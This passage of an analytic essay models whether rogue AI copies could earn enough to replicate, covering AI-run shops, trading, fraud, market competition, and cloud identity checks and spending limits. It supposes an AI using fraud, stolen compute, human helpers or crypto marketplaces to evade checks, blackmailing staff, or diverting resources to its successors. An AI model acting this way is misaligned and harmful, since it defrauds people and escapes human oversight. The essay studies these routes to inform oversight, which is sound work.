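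Luna made obvious mistakes, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also let its staff take time off when nobody could replace them, so the shop had to close. According to etailment, Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. If so, a developer who cared only about profit might get better results than Andon Labs has.

The other business is a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona has managed since April 2026. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first few months, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, a report in Hebrew. Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. Customers' curiosity may explain much of the income, since Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700 soon after the opening.

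Andon Labs later switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which was more careful with money. But in November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

Mona also had trouble with identity checks. In Sweden, people need an app called BankID for most business dealings, including signing contracts and applying to the authorities. The app is tied to a person's national identity number, so Mona could not get BankID.

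An AI copy that needed money would probably not open a café. An online business would avoid rent, wages and unsold food, and many cafés run by people fail too. The cost of the AI is harder to dismiss, because an online business would also have to pay it.

### Trading

Trading requires no customers or reputation. Qu and colleagues describe it as a possible source of income for agents, citing several research projects on AI traders. Tests of such systems usually replay past prices, and a model may have learned from its training data what happened next.

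A contest called Alpha Arena avoided this problem by using live markets and real money. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent, and a DeepSeek model gained about 5 per cent. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60 per cent of its stake. Together, the six models lost over a quarter of the $60,000.

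The winner's profit of about $2,200 comes to more than $5 per hour of the contest, which is more than enough to rent a chip. But each model competed only once, over a short period and with risky investments, so at least one of the six could easily have made a large profit by luck. Nof1 also provided the accounts and the capital.

Running more copies doesn't multiply trading profits the way it might multiply wages. Ten copies with $1,000 each have no more to invest than one copy with $10,000. If they all use the same model, they are also likely to make similar bets and lose money at the same time.

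### Agents built to pay their own way

Some developers have tried to build the whole loop into an agent. The best-known attempt is Automaton, an open-source program from early 2026. Its creator, Sigil Wen, describes an automaton as an AI agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. It must also earn money to keep running: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

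Automaton agents pay their bills from wallets of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. This lets them buy compute without a bank account or a person to approve each payment.

In February 2026, Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running on their own and upgrading themselves, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said they were competing to make money from prediction markets and software sales, and were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes.

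None of this is income. The number of agents includes all those that had been started and still had credit, which might have come from their owners. The $1,000 is an expense. If a single agent spent it in ten minutes, that agent would need to earn $6,000 an hour to keep going at that rate.

The agents buy their compute and access to AI models from Wen's own closed-source platform, Conway Cloud, which is the project's main commercial product, according to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Wen has said he bought more servers to expand it. That is a sign of demand for hosting, but it doesn't show that the agents earn money, because the platform can collect fees from agents that never make a sale as long as people keep funding the agents. The agents also depend on the platform for their models, so they are less independent than Wen's description implies.

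No published accounts show that an Automaton agent has covered its costs. Such evidence should be fairly easy to provide, because public blockchains record stablecoin payments. It would have to identify the senders, since a top-up from an agent's owner can look like a payment from a customer.

Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, is a stronger example of an agent becoming rich. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. Strangers then created a joke cryptocurrency inspired by its posts and sent the chatbot some. Within months its holdings were worth more than $1 million, which would have been enough to run a chatbot for many years. But the money came from a gift and a burst of speculation, and Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, continued to supervise it. Other agents could not rely on repeating this, because a joke cryptocurrency is valuable only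 while enough buyers are interested in it.

### Fraud

An agent willing to break the law would have other ways to earn money. Fraud suits AI in some respects, because it can take place entirely online and one program can talk to many potential victims at once. A fraudster also doesn't need to produce work that would satisfy a client.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. A thousandth of that, $16.6 million, would be enough to keep about 830 copies running all year in the earlier example, where a copy lasts 30 days and needs $2.28 an hour.

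But the total combines what many separate groups took from hundreds of thousands of victims, so it doesn't show that a new entrant could take even a thousandth of it. Some of these groups have spent years building up stolen data, contacts and ways to move money. A newcomer would have to find victims the existing groups had missed, or compete with them for the same ones.

Criminals also keep less than their victims lose. Banks stop or recover some payments, and the people who launder the rest take a share. An AI without a legal identity would probably rely heavily on launderers, who might keep everything. But many victims never report their losses, so the true total is higher than the official figure.

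Fraud might raise the replacement ratio by increasing a copy's earnings, but it would also raise the takedown rate, because victims complain and banks and police have reason to investigate. A copy that earned twice as much but lasted a quarter as long would pay for fewer successors unless its margin rose at least fourfold. That is possible if the copy was barely profitable before. For example, if it costs $2 an hour to run, doubling its earnings from $2.50 to $5 an hour raises its margin from 50 cents to $3.

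### Has an agent funded itself?

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI agent can fund itself for a sustained period without human help. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues called the evidence for this limited, and the AI-run shops that have published results since then have lost money. A convincing demonstration would last several months and count every cost, with income from customers unconnected to the agent's owner. The agent would also have to find its own work and operate without anyone rescuing it.

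Profitable agents could exist without the public knowing, because their owners would have good reason to keep quiet to stop others from copying them. Many businesses also make money with the help of AI, and in some of them AI may do most of the work. But these businesses still have an owner who can open a bank account, sign a contract and step in when something goes wrong, and it's hard for outsiders to tell how much the owner contributes to the earnings.

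The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents would become more capable once they could support themselves, because each generation would pass on better tools and strategies to the next. If that is right, a small profit could grow into a larger one without any improvement in the underlying models. But the process can't begin until an agent earns enough to support itself. For now, Luna and Mona, the agents publicly documented in the most detail, often cost as much to run as their businesses take in.

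## Competition and the shrinking margin on AI labour

In most of these tests, an agent competed with human sellers or had no competitors. If agents could earn enough to cover their own costs, companies would run them too, and an AI acting alone would be selling the same labour as these lawful rivals. Economists usually argue that new sellers enter such a market as long as there is a profit to make, and that their entry removes the profit. If this applies to AI labour, the loop could run out of money to reinvest even if every copy did excellent work.

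### How competition removes the margin

Segerie's test is whether an AI can earn enough to pay for the servers it runs on. An AI that passed could probably earn somewhat more than that, and a person who ran it could keep the difference. A company would therefore have good reason to start the loop before any AI did so alone. It would rent servers, sell the agent's work and spend the profit on more servers. Eventually it would let the agent rent the servers and start new copies itself, because doing this by hand is tedious. People could still shut down any copy that misbehaved, so this is non-autonomous replication. It requires less of an AI than full independence does, so it should come first.

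Suppose many companies can run the same open-weight model for $2 an hour, and an hour of its work sells for $2.50. Each company can make another 50 cents an hour by starting another copy, so they all start more. To find work for the new copies, the companies cut their prices. They also need more chips, which pushes up the rent on chips. Both changes shrink the margin, and companies stop adding copies only when one more wouldn't cover its costs.

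AI copies end up with almost nothing to reinvest, whether work or chips are scarcer. If work is scarcer, the margin shrinks mostly through lower prices, which benefit clients. If chips are scarcer, chip owners benefit from higher rents.

The price can also settle below what a rogue population needs to earn. A lawful company rarely loses copies to bans, and it can add many copies to one account. If it spends $20 to set up a copy that lasts a year, replacing lost copies adds about a fifth of a cent to its hourly costs, so competition can push the price down to just over $2 an hour. In the earlier example, where a new copy costs $200 and lasts 30 days, a rogue population needs $2.28 an hour. The table shows what happens to the rogue population as its earnings fall.

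| A copy earns per hour | Margin | *ρ* | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 50 cents | 1.8 | doubles in 26 days |
| $2.40 | 40 cents | 1.44 | doubles in 47 days |
| $2.30 | 30 cents | 1.08 | doubles in 260 days |
| $2.20 | 20 cents | 0.72 | halves in 74 days |
| $2.10 | 10 cents | 0.36 | halves in 32 days |
| $2.00 | 0 | 0 | halves in 21 days |

A 9 per cent fall in earnings is enough to stop the growth, even though each copy still earns 28 cents an hour more than it costs to run. If earnings fell to $2.20 an hour, the rogue population would shrink, while lawful companies could still profit by expanding.

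A copy that earned $20 an hour could still cover its costs after a much larger drop in price, but its $18 margin would also attract more companies. The margin would last longer if those companies found it hard to offer the same work.

### What a rogue AI pays extra

So far the example has assumed that a rogue AI pays the same rent and charges the same prices as everyone else. It would probably have to pay higher rent and charge lower prices.

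Companies get cheaper compute by signing multi-year contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed more compute than it had reserved and bought $5.0 billion of it at short notice, about half of its total for the quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A rogue AI could hardly sign such a contract, so it would pay the short-term price for all its compute. It might also find nothing to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the research firm asked every small cloud company it knew for a small cluster of chips, and other customers had already taken them all.

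A seller without contracts or a reputation would also miss many of the best customers. Just over 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, bring in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Organisations that spend this much usually want to know who they are dealing with. An anonymous seller would have to look for smaller jobs or offer a discount.

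These handicaps add up. If a rogue copy paid 20 per cent more to run, it would need $2.68 an hour instead of $2.28. If clients also paid it 10 per cent less than they paid known companies, the market price would have to be $2.98 before the population could grow. That is almost 50 per cent more than a lawful rival needs to stay in business. The percentages are only illustrative, but even with half of each, the rogue AI would need a much higher price than its rivals.

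### The finances of the company-run loop

Anthropic's margins have widened despite strong competition, which seems at first to contradict the argument. In the first half of 2025, the company kept 12 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers. A year later it kept 85 cents, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to companies that resell its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue per dollar of total compute spending rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

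This margin depended on things a new entrant would not have. Anthropic had reserved compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs did not rise with demand. Demand then exceeded the available compute, so there was little reason to compete on price. Above all, Anthropic owned models that its competitors could not copy. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. To keep producing new models, Anthropic put at least two-thirds of its compute in the first half of 2026 into training, research and internal use. A rogue AI that escaped with one model would avoid these research costs, but it would have no newer model to sell six months later.

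A rogue agent that bought model access from Anthropic through an API would pay the company's margin. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so customers paid on average almost $7 for each dollar Anthropic spent on serving them. If Anthropic sold finished work itself, it could do the same job with the same model for about a seventh of the agent's model costs.

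A rogue model running open weights would avoid this mark-up, but it would compete at the cheaper end of the market. According to Yeni Şafak, open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Nearly two-thirds of the spending there still went to Anthropic.

Even Anthropic's earnings have not always covered its costs. In the third quarter, its revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding that charge and share-based payments, its operating margin still fell from 19 to 15 per cent, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company estimates that price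 cuts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic's business generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months. But the company had committed to pay $69.8 billion in the following year, mostly for compute, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Companies raise money from investors to cover such gaps. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offers its shares to the public, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. The company already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments.

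OpenAI has filed its own prospectus confidentially, so outsiders can't compare its margins in the same detail. Its annualized revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling.

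A lawful company with this much money and patient investors could sell AI labour at a loss for years to win customers, although in economic theory sellers will not accept a margin below zero indefinitely. If this competition pushed the margin below zero, a rogue AI population with no savings would start shrinking immediately.

### Falling costs

Competition would matter less if a rogue AI's costs fell faster than its prices. AI is getting cheaper very quickly, but the savings are available to its competitors too.

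*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

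Suppose that a copy rents a chip for $2 an hour and finishes ten tasks in that time, which it sells for 25 cents each. A year later, if the price of the task has fallen 13-fold, it sells for about 2 cents. What happens to the copy depends on the model it is running:

- If it still has the old model, it takes in 19 cents an hour and pays the same $2 rent. At a steady 13-fold yearly fall, the population stops growing after about 13 days, and each copy starts losing money after about a month.
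- If it has switched to a model that is 13 times as efficient, it can do 130 tasks an hour and earn $2.50 again. *ρ* is still 1.8, but the copy has to find 13 times as much work.
- If it gets the efficient model while clients are still paying 25 cents, it can earn $32.50 an hour, with a *ρ* of about 110.

A rogue population therefore gains from falling costs only if it gets better models before its competitors do. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Those models can undercut an older open model on price as well as outperform it.

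An AI that wanted its own weights to survive would soon become unprofitable if it kept running them. It could switch to a newer open-weight model, but its earnings would then pay for copies of a different model.

The 13-fold figure is based on test scores, and the price of finished work may fall more slowly because a job also involves retries, checking and dealing with the client. Estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. Market prices have fallen too. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20 per cent in September. The same report cites figures from Morningstar, an investment research firm, that put the fall in the price of processing text with AI at 97 per cent since the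 end of 2024.

Revenue can grow as prices fall if people buy much more. In the first eight months of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion a year while prices were falling. As long as demand grows this fast, even latecomers may find work, but they will compete for chips with everyone else meeting that demand.

### How a rogue AI might keep a margin

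Competitors take time to enter a market, and some kinds of income are not open to everyone. A rogue AI could therefore keep a margin in several ways, though most would be temporary.

**Prices might adjust slowly.** Many clients still pay rates based on human wages and may take a while to learn that an AI can do the work more cheaply. A three-month delay would let the population that earns $2.50 grow about 11-fold. It would then start to shrink, unless it had found better-paid work. Ånestrand's forecast implies a doubling time of 12 days, and at that rate the population would grow about 180-fold over the same period.

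Some prices change too quickly for this to help much. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that competition and better technology soon remove the premium companies can charge for a new ability. Prices that are slow to rise can also work against a buyer of compute. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* said that AI companies preferred to limit each customer's use rather than raise prices. A copy could then be unable to get more compute even if it could afford it.

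**A stronger model's work could sell for more, but only while the model stays ahead.** The best open models trail the closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a fixed level of ability would be hard to turn into a lasting market advantage, because models that run on a home computer catch up within a year.

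However, a few months could be plenty of time for growth. A population earning $20 an hour would double in about 27 hours, even with the two-day start-up delay. Four months is enough for more than 100 doublings, so the population would run out of work or chips long before rivals caught up. Competition might still shrink it afterwards.

A leaked model would have this advantage only if its developer had not yet released it. The developer has the same weights, better access to compute and existing customers, so it could remove most of the advantage by selling access to the model. The developer might hesitate if it had withheld the model because the model was dangerous.

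Lawful companies can't compete in crime, but a rogue AI would still have to compete with human criminals, who can use AI models too. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, according to Sacra. Many of those breaches may have had nothing to do with crime, but they show that paying customers don't always follow the rules.

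Even so, income from crime could last longer than a technical lead. The threat of prison keeps most people out of crime, and those who take the risk want to be paid for it. An AI that was indifferent to prison might accept less. Its margin would last as long as the law deterred its competitors, which could be indefinitely. However, fraud would also raise the takedown rate.

**A copy on stolen compute pays no rent.** If companies that rent compute at $2 an hour have pushed the price of an hour's work down to $2, a copy on a stolen machine can still keep nearly all of it. With a $200 set-up cost and a 30-day life, its *ρ* would be about 7. The copy keeps this advantage until the machine's owner finds it, because lawful companies still have to pay rent. At a margin of $2 an hour, the average copy would have to keep its machine for just over four days for the population to grow.

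### Replication inside lawful companies

Even if competition keeps rogue AIs poor, AIs could still gain power inside the companies that outcompeted them. If companies run most of the copies, an AI that wanted power would have to work through the people in charge, perhaps by persuading, paying or blackmailing them. AIs could also gain power without any such plan, through small errors that markets fail to correct.

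*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which AI-run machines make consumer goods and more machines. The machines need electricity, which is in fixed supply. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, which inherit that software.

Firms enter or leave until profits are zero, as in the argument above. In the economy without AI, the machine market balances when each machine produces exactly one replacement, which is equivalent to *ρ* = 1. Consumers get the remaining output.

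Ely and Szentes then consider an error that makes a few machines turn slightly more of their output into new machines. These machines would multiply faster than the others and pass the fault on to their descendants. Whether they took over would depend on how well buyers could recognise them.

If buyers could tell exactly what software each machine had, machines with the fault would sell for less, so firms would use fewer of them and they would eventually disappear. The efficient economy is stable under these conditions.

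But suppose buyers can judge a machine's behaviour only imperfectly, from its output. They would rarely notice a very small fault, so the price would hardly change. The fault's advantage in reproduction would also be small, but as the fault gets smaller, the advantage shrinks more slowly than the market's penalty. For example, if the advantage were proportional to the fault and the penalty to its square, making the fault ten times smaller would cut the advantage tenfold and the penalty a hundredfold. For a small enough fault, the advantage would always be larger than the penalty.

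The machines could then drift further from what people wanted. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless AI is perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines and people to consume nothing. More precise signals do not change this result.

The proof makes the zero-margin argument less reassuring. A rogue population that buys its own compute needs a profit to grow, but machines inside a firm can multiply at zero profit by diverting some of what they produce. Anyone relying on competition to control AI replication would need a separate reason to think companies can see what their own systems are doing.

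The model is less convincing as a forecast. It shows which outcome is stable, but not whether an economy would take ten years or a thousand to reach it. Prices are also the only possible check on the faulty machines in the model, whereas real companies can inspect, retrain or switch off their systems, and people would presumably object long before consumption reached zero. The model is most relevant to faults too small or gradual for anyone to notice.

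People at AI companies already choose to put much of their output back into AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. People chose to spend two-thirds of the company's compute on research and other internal work. If the AI systems involved shifted another one per cent towards their own successors, the change would be very hard to detect from the accounts.

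## Identity checks and account limits

A company that runs AI copies already has accounts with the firms that host them. A rogue model or agent would need its own accounts, and money might not be enough to get them. Compute sellers usually want a name, a payment method, and a record of paid bills before they rent out much hardware.

These demands add to the set-up cost, *K*. How much they add depends on what it takes to open an account and how many copies can run on it.

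### Opening an account

Cloud companies rent out computers on which customers can run almost any software. Regulators call this infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked how providers checked their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the 21 comments the department received. Providers had no standard set of questions, but they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

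An email address proves very little about who is opening an account. Payment is more of an obstacle, because a bank has usually checked the identity of anyone who holds a card. A cloud company that takes only cards therefore benefits from the bank's check without making one itself. An AI with a cryptocurrency wallet but no bank account would need either a provider that accepts cryptocurrency or a person willing to pay on its behalf.

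Providers usually limit how much hardware a new customer can rent. They raise the limit as the customer pays its bills, or when it applies for more and explains why. Staff can ask for documents before approving an application, or refuse it. So a customer who signed up in five minutes with a card may still have to answer questions before it can rent an expensive chip.

Once the account is open, though, a program renting servers would not look strange, because businesses routinely let software rent and release them. The difficult part for an AI is opening the account, when it must pass for a person or company or have one act for it. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, got stuck at this stage because it could not get BankID.

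### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

No US law requires cloud companies in general to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to require this in January 2024, after orders from President Trump in 2021 and President Biden in 2023. The department was mainly concerned about foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack, then moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented from foreign resellers, who might not record who their customers were.

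The proposal would require each US provider to have a written "customer identification program". According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, including any cryptocurrency wallet, and record the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or some other method. If it couldn't, it might refuse the customer, or restrict, monitor or close the account.

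Providers would also have to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed and make sure their foreign resellers ran the same checks. A company could avoid these duties by showing that it already had a good programme for preventing abuse, as Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

The identity checks would apply to rentals of any size, including free trials and the smallest server, so they would cover a foreign customer who rented a few GPUs to run a finished model. A separate duty to report customers to the government would apply only when a foreign customer trained a large model with dangerous capabilities, not when the customer ran a model that somebody else had trained.

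The biggest gap is that the checks would not apply to an account if the customer and all its owners were US persons, a term that includes anyone located in the United States. A provider would still have to use "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claimed to be US persons, so a false claim might fail. But a US person who opened an account on behalf of an AI could pass without lying.

The proposal also has no category for an AI that acts for itself. It defines a customer as an individual or an organisation, and an individual as a natural person. Companies would have to name their beneficial owners, the people who own at least a quarter of the company or exercise substantial control over it. Even if an AI made all of a company's decisions, the provider would record the names of the people who had signed the papers.

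A rogue agent would mostly fall outside the proposal, because it buys answers from a model instead of renting a computer. The definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) covers only services on which customers can run software they choose. The checks could apply to the server that runs the agent's own program, but that server may be small and cheap.

Commerce appears to have neither finalised the proposal nor withdrawn it. AGORA's March 2025 copy of the text still listed it as a proposal, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order. In January 2026, a draft bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have ordered Commerce to write similar rules within 180 days, which suggests they did not yet exist (US House of Representatives, 2026). Like the proposal, the bill covers only foreign customers. Its stated purpose is to find out whether certain foreign organisations use American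 data centres to train AI.

### The rule on remote access to chips

Commerce did issue a rule in November 2026 that makes companies look into who uses their computers, but its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting round American export controls. Those controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries.

A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under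 US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this "notably low", which is true for a data centre business, but it is very high for a rogue AI. Renting 750 chips at $2 an hour would cost about $13 million a year. If each copy needed one chip, a population that doubled every 26 days would take about eight months to grow from one copy to 750. A customer with eight H100s would be at about 1 per cent of the threshold, and an AI without a headquarters in one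 of those countries would not count towards it.

The rule might still affect small customers indirectly. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) says that exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a reason to ask all its customers who they are. But it only needs to establish that they have no connection with the listed countries, and an AI working through a helper in Canada could show that as easily as anyone else.

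It is also unclear whether the rule is fully lawful. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not.

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A companion bill, the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. The Senate had not voted by July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that the bill was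 not yet law.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act hoped to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include three other chip measures in that bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

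The act would let Commerce regulate foreign persons who use controlled equipment over a network, when that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It would not itself require anyone to check a customer's identity. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes this as a power to license remote access. The bill sets no minimum amount of computing power, so Commerce could in theory write rules that applied to a single chip, but the sponsors are mainly concerned about Chinese companies.

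| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Would it reach a few rented GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 customer identification proposal | Proposal only | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
| Gottheimer's bill | Draft from January 2026 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
| Remote Access Security Act | Through the House but not the Senate | Foreign persons using controlled chips remotely | Only if Commerce wrote rules that did |
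| November 2026 rule | In force | Companies based in Macau or the 22 listed countries | No, it starts at about 750 H100s |

The Commerce Department has attached similar conditions to some older chips that it licenses American companies to sell to China. Under a January 2026 rule, buyers need procedures for checking their customers and face restrictions on renting the chips to remote users in eight places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes these conditions, which apply only to chips sold under these licences.

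China has required real-name registration for many internet services since 2017, and its large cloud companies verify their customers. The European Union's AI Act regulates the people who develop, sell and use AI systems, but doesn't require cloud companies to check who rents a server. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government would then know where the chips are, but not who is renting them.

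### What sellers ask for without a law

Some AI developers check identities voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

A limit of this kind could slow a population of rogue agents considerably, because it restricts how often they can reuse the same helper. Suppose each account can run five copies and lasts 30 days on average. A population of 1,000 copies would need 200 accounts at any time and would have to replace all of them about once a month. Over 90 days it would use up the documents of about 600 people, who would be much harder to find than two or three willing helpers.

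But the requirement applied only to certain models. An agent that failed the check could use a weaker model from the same company, or an open-weight model from a host that required less identification. It would lose some earning power, which would matter most if clients paid extra for work that only the best models could do.

Developers also have commercial and political reasons for excluding customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by firms from places where it doesn't sell its models, such as China. Like the export rules, this policy depends on who owns the customer, so it would not stop an agent using the account of an ordinary American company.

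A rogue model has a copy of its own weights, so developers' checks don't affect it. It still needs hardware, but it could rent this from suppliers other than the big cloud companies. Some online marketplaces let people and small data centres rent out spare GPUs, and some of these accept cryptocurrency and ask for little or no identification. Conway Cloud, the platform behind the Automaton agents, was designed for AI customers.

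Machines on small marketplaces vary in quality, and their owners may withdraw them without much notice, which would shorten a copy's average life. Many have gaming chips that can't hold the largest models. But a population of copies needs only one seller that will keep accepting its payments.

### Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

Providers use several kinds of limit to control how much compute an account can use. A rate limit caps the number of requests, or the amount of text, that an account can send to a model each minute. A quota caps how much hardware an account can rent at once. A spending cap sets a maximum bill, usually for each month.

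Providers introduced these limits for ordinary business reasons. A customer with a stolen card could run up an enormous bill in a weekend, and a badly written program could take up capacity that others had paid for. Amazon's cloud business has long set the standard quota for its most powerful line of GPU servers at zero, so a new customer has to apply before renting one.

OpenAI's 2025 usage tiers show how quickly such limits can rise. A customer moved up a tier after paying a set total and waiting a set time from its first payment. The table's last column shows how many copies each monthly cap could support if each copy ran nonstop and spent its whole $2 an hour on the API, or $1,440 in 30 days.

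| Total paid so far | Days since first payment | Monthly spending cap | Copies it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | none | $100 | 0.07 |
| $50 | 7 | $500 | 0.35 |
| $100 | 7 | $1,000 | 0.7 |
| $250 | 14 | $5,000 | 3.5 |
| $1,000 | 30 | $200,000 | 139 |

Providers often revise such figures, so the pattern matters more than the exact amounts. The account could not support one copy full time for the first two weeks, but after a month and $1,000 it could support well over a hundred. Limits were low for new customers and much higher for those who had paid on time, as a self-funding AI would try to do.

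The waiting periods make early detection more useful. If providers close accounts at random after an average of 30 days, 63 per cent stay open for the 14 days needed to reach the fourth tier, but only 37 per cent stay open long enough to reach the fifth. If the average were 10 days, only 5 per cent would reach the fifth.

When several limits apply, the lowest one determines how many copies can run. Suppose an account has a quota of eight GPUs and a spending cap of $5,000 a month, and each copy needs one GPU at $2 an hour. The quota allows eight copies, but the spending cap covers only three running all month. Raising the quota to 100 GPUs would not increase that number.

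### Combining the limits with the identity check

An account is expensive to get but can serve several copies, so the copies share its cost. If a verified account costs *I* and supports *L* copies, and the rest of the set-up cost for each copy is *k*, then

*K* = *k* + *I*/*L*

Here *I* includes all the expenses of getting the account, such as a helper's fee or the cost of registering a company. Suppose *k* is $140 and a verified account costs $300 and supports five copies. Each copy's share of the account is $60, which added to *k* gives a set-up cost of $200, as in the base example, where *ρ* is 1.8.

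If the provider lets each account run only one copy, *K* rises to $440 and *ρ* falls to 0.82. The population that earned $2.50 an hour and doubled every 26 days now shrinks, even though accounts are no harder to get.

The identity check and the limit strengthen each other, because the check raises the cost of an account and the limit reduces the number of copies that cost is spread over. Making an account five times as expensive multiplies the cost per copy by five, and so does allowing it a fifth as many copies. Doing both multiplies it by 25.

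| Cost of an account (*I*) | Copies per account (*L*) | Set-up cost (*K*) | *ρ* if a copy earns $2.50 | *ρ* if a copy earns $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 50 | $146 | 2.5 | 89 |
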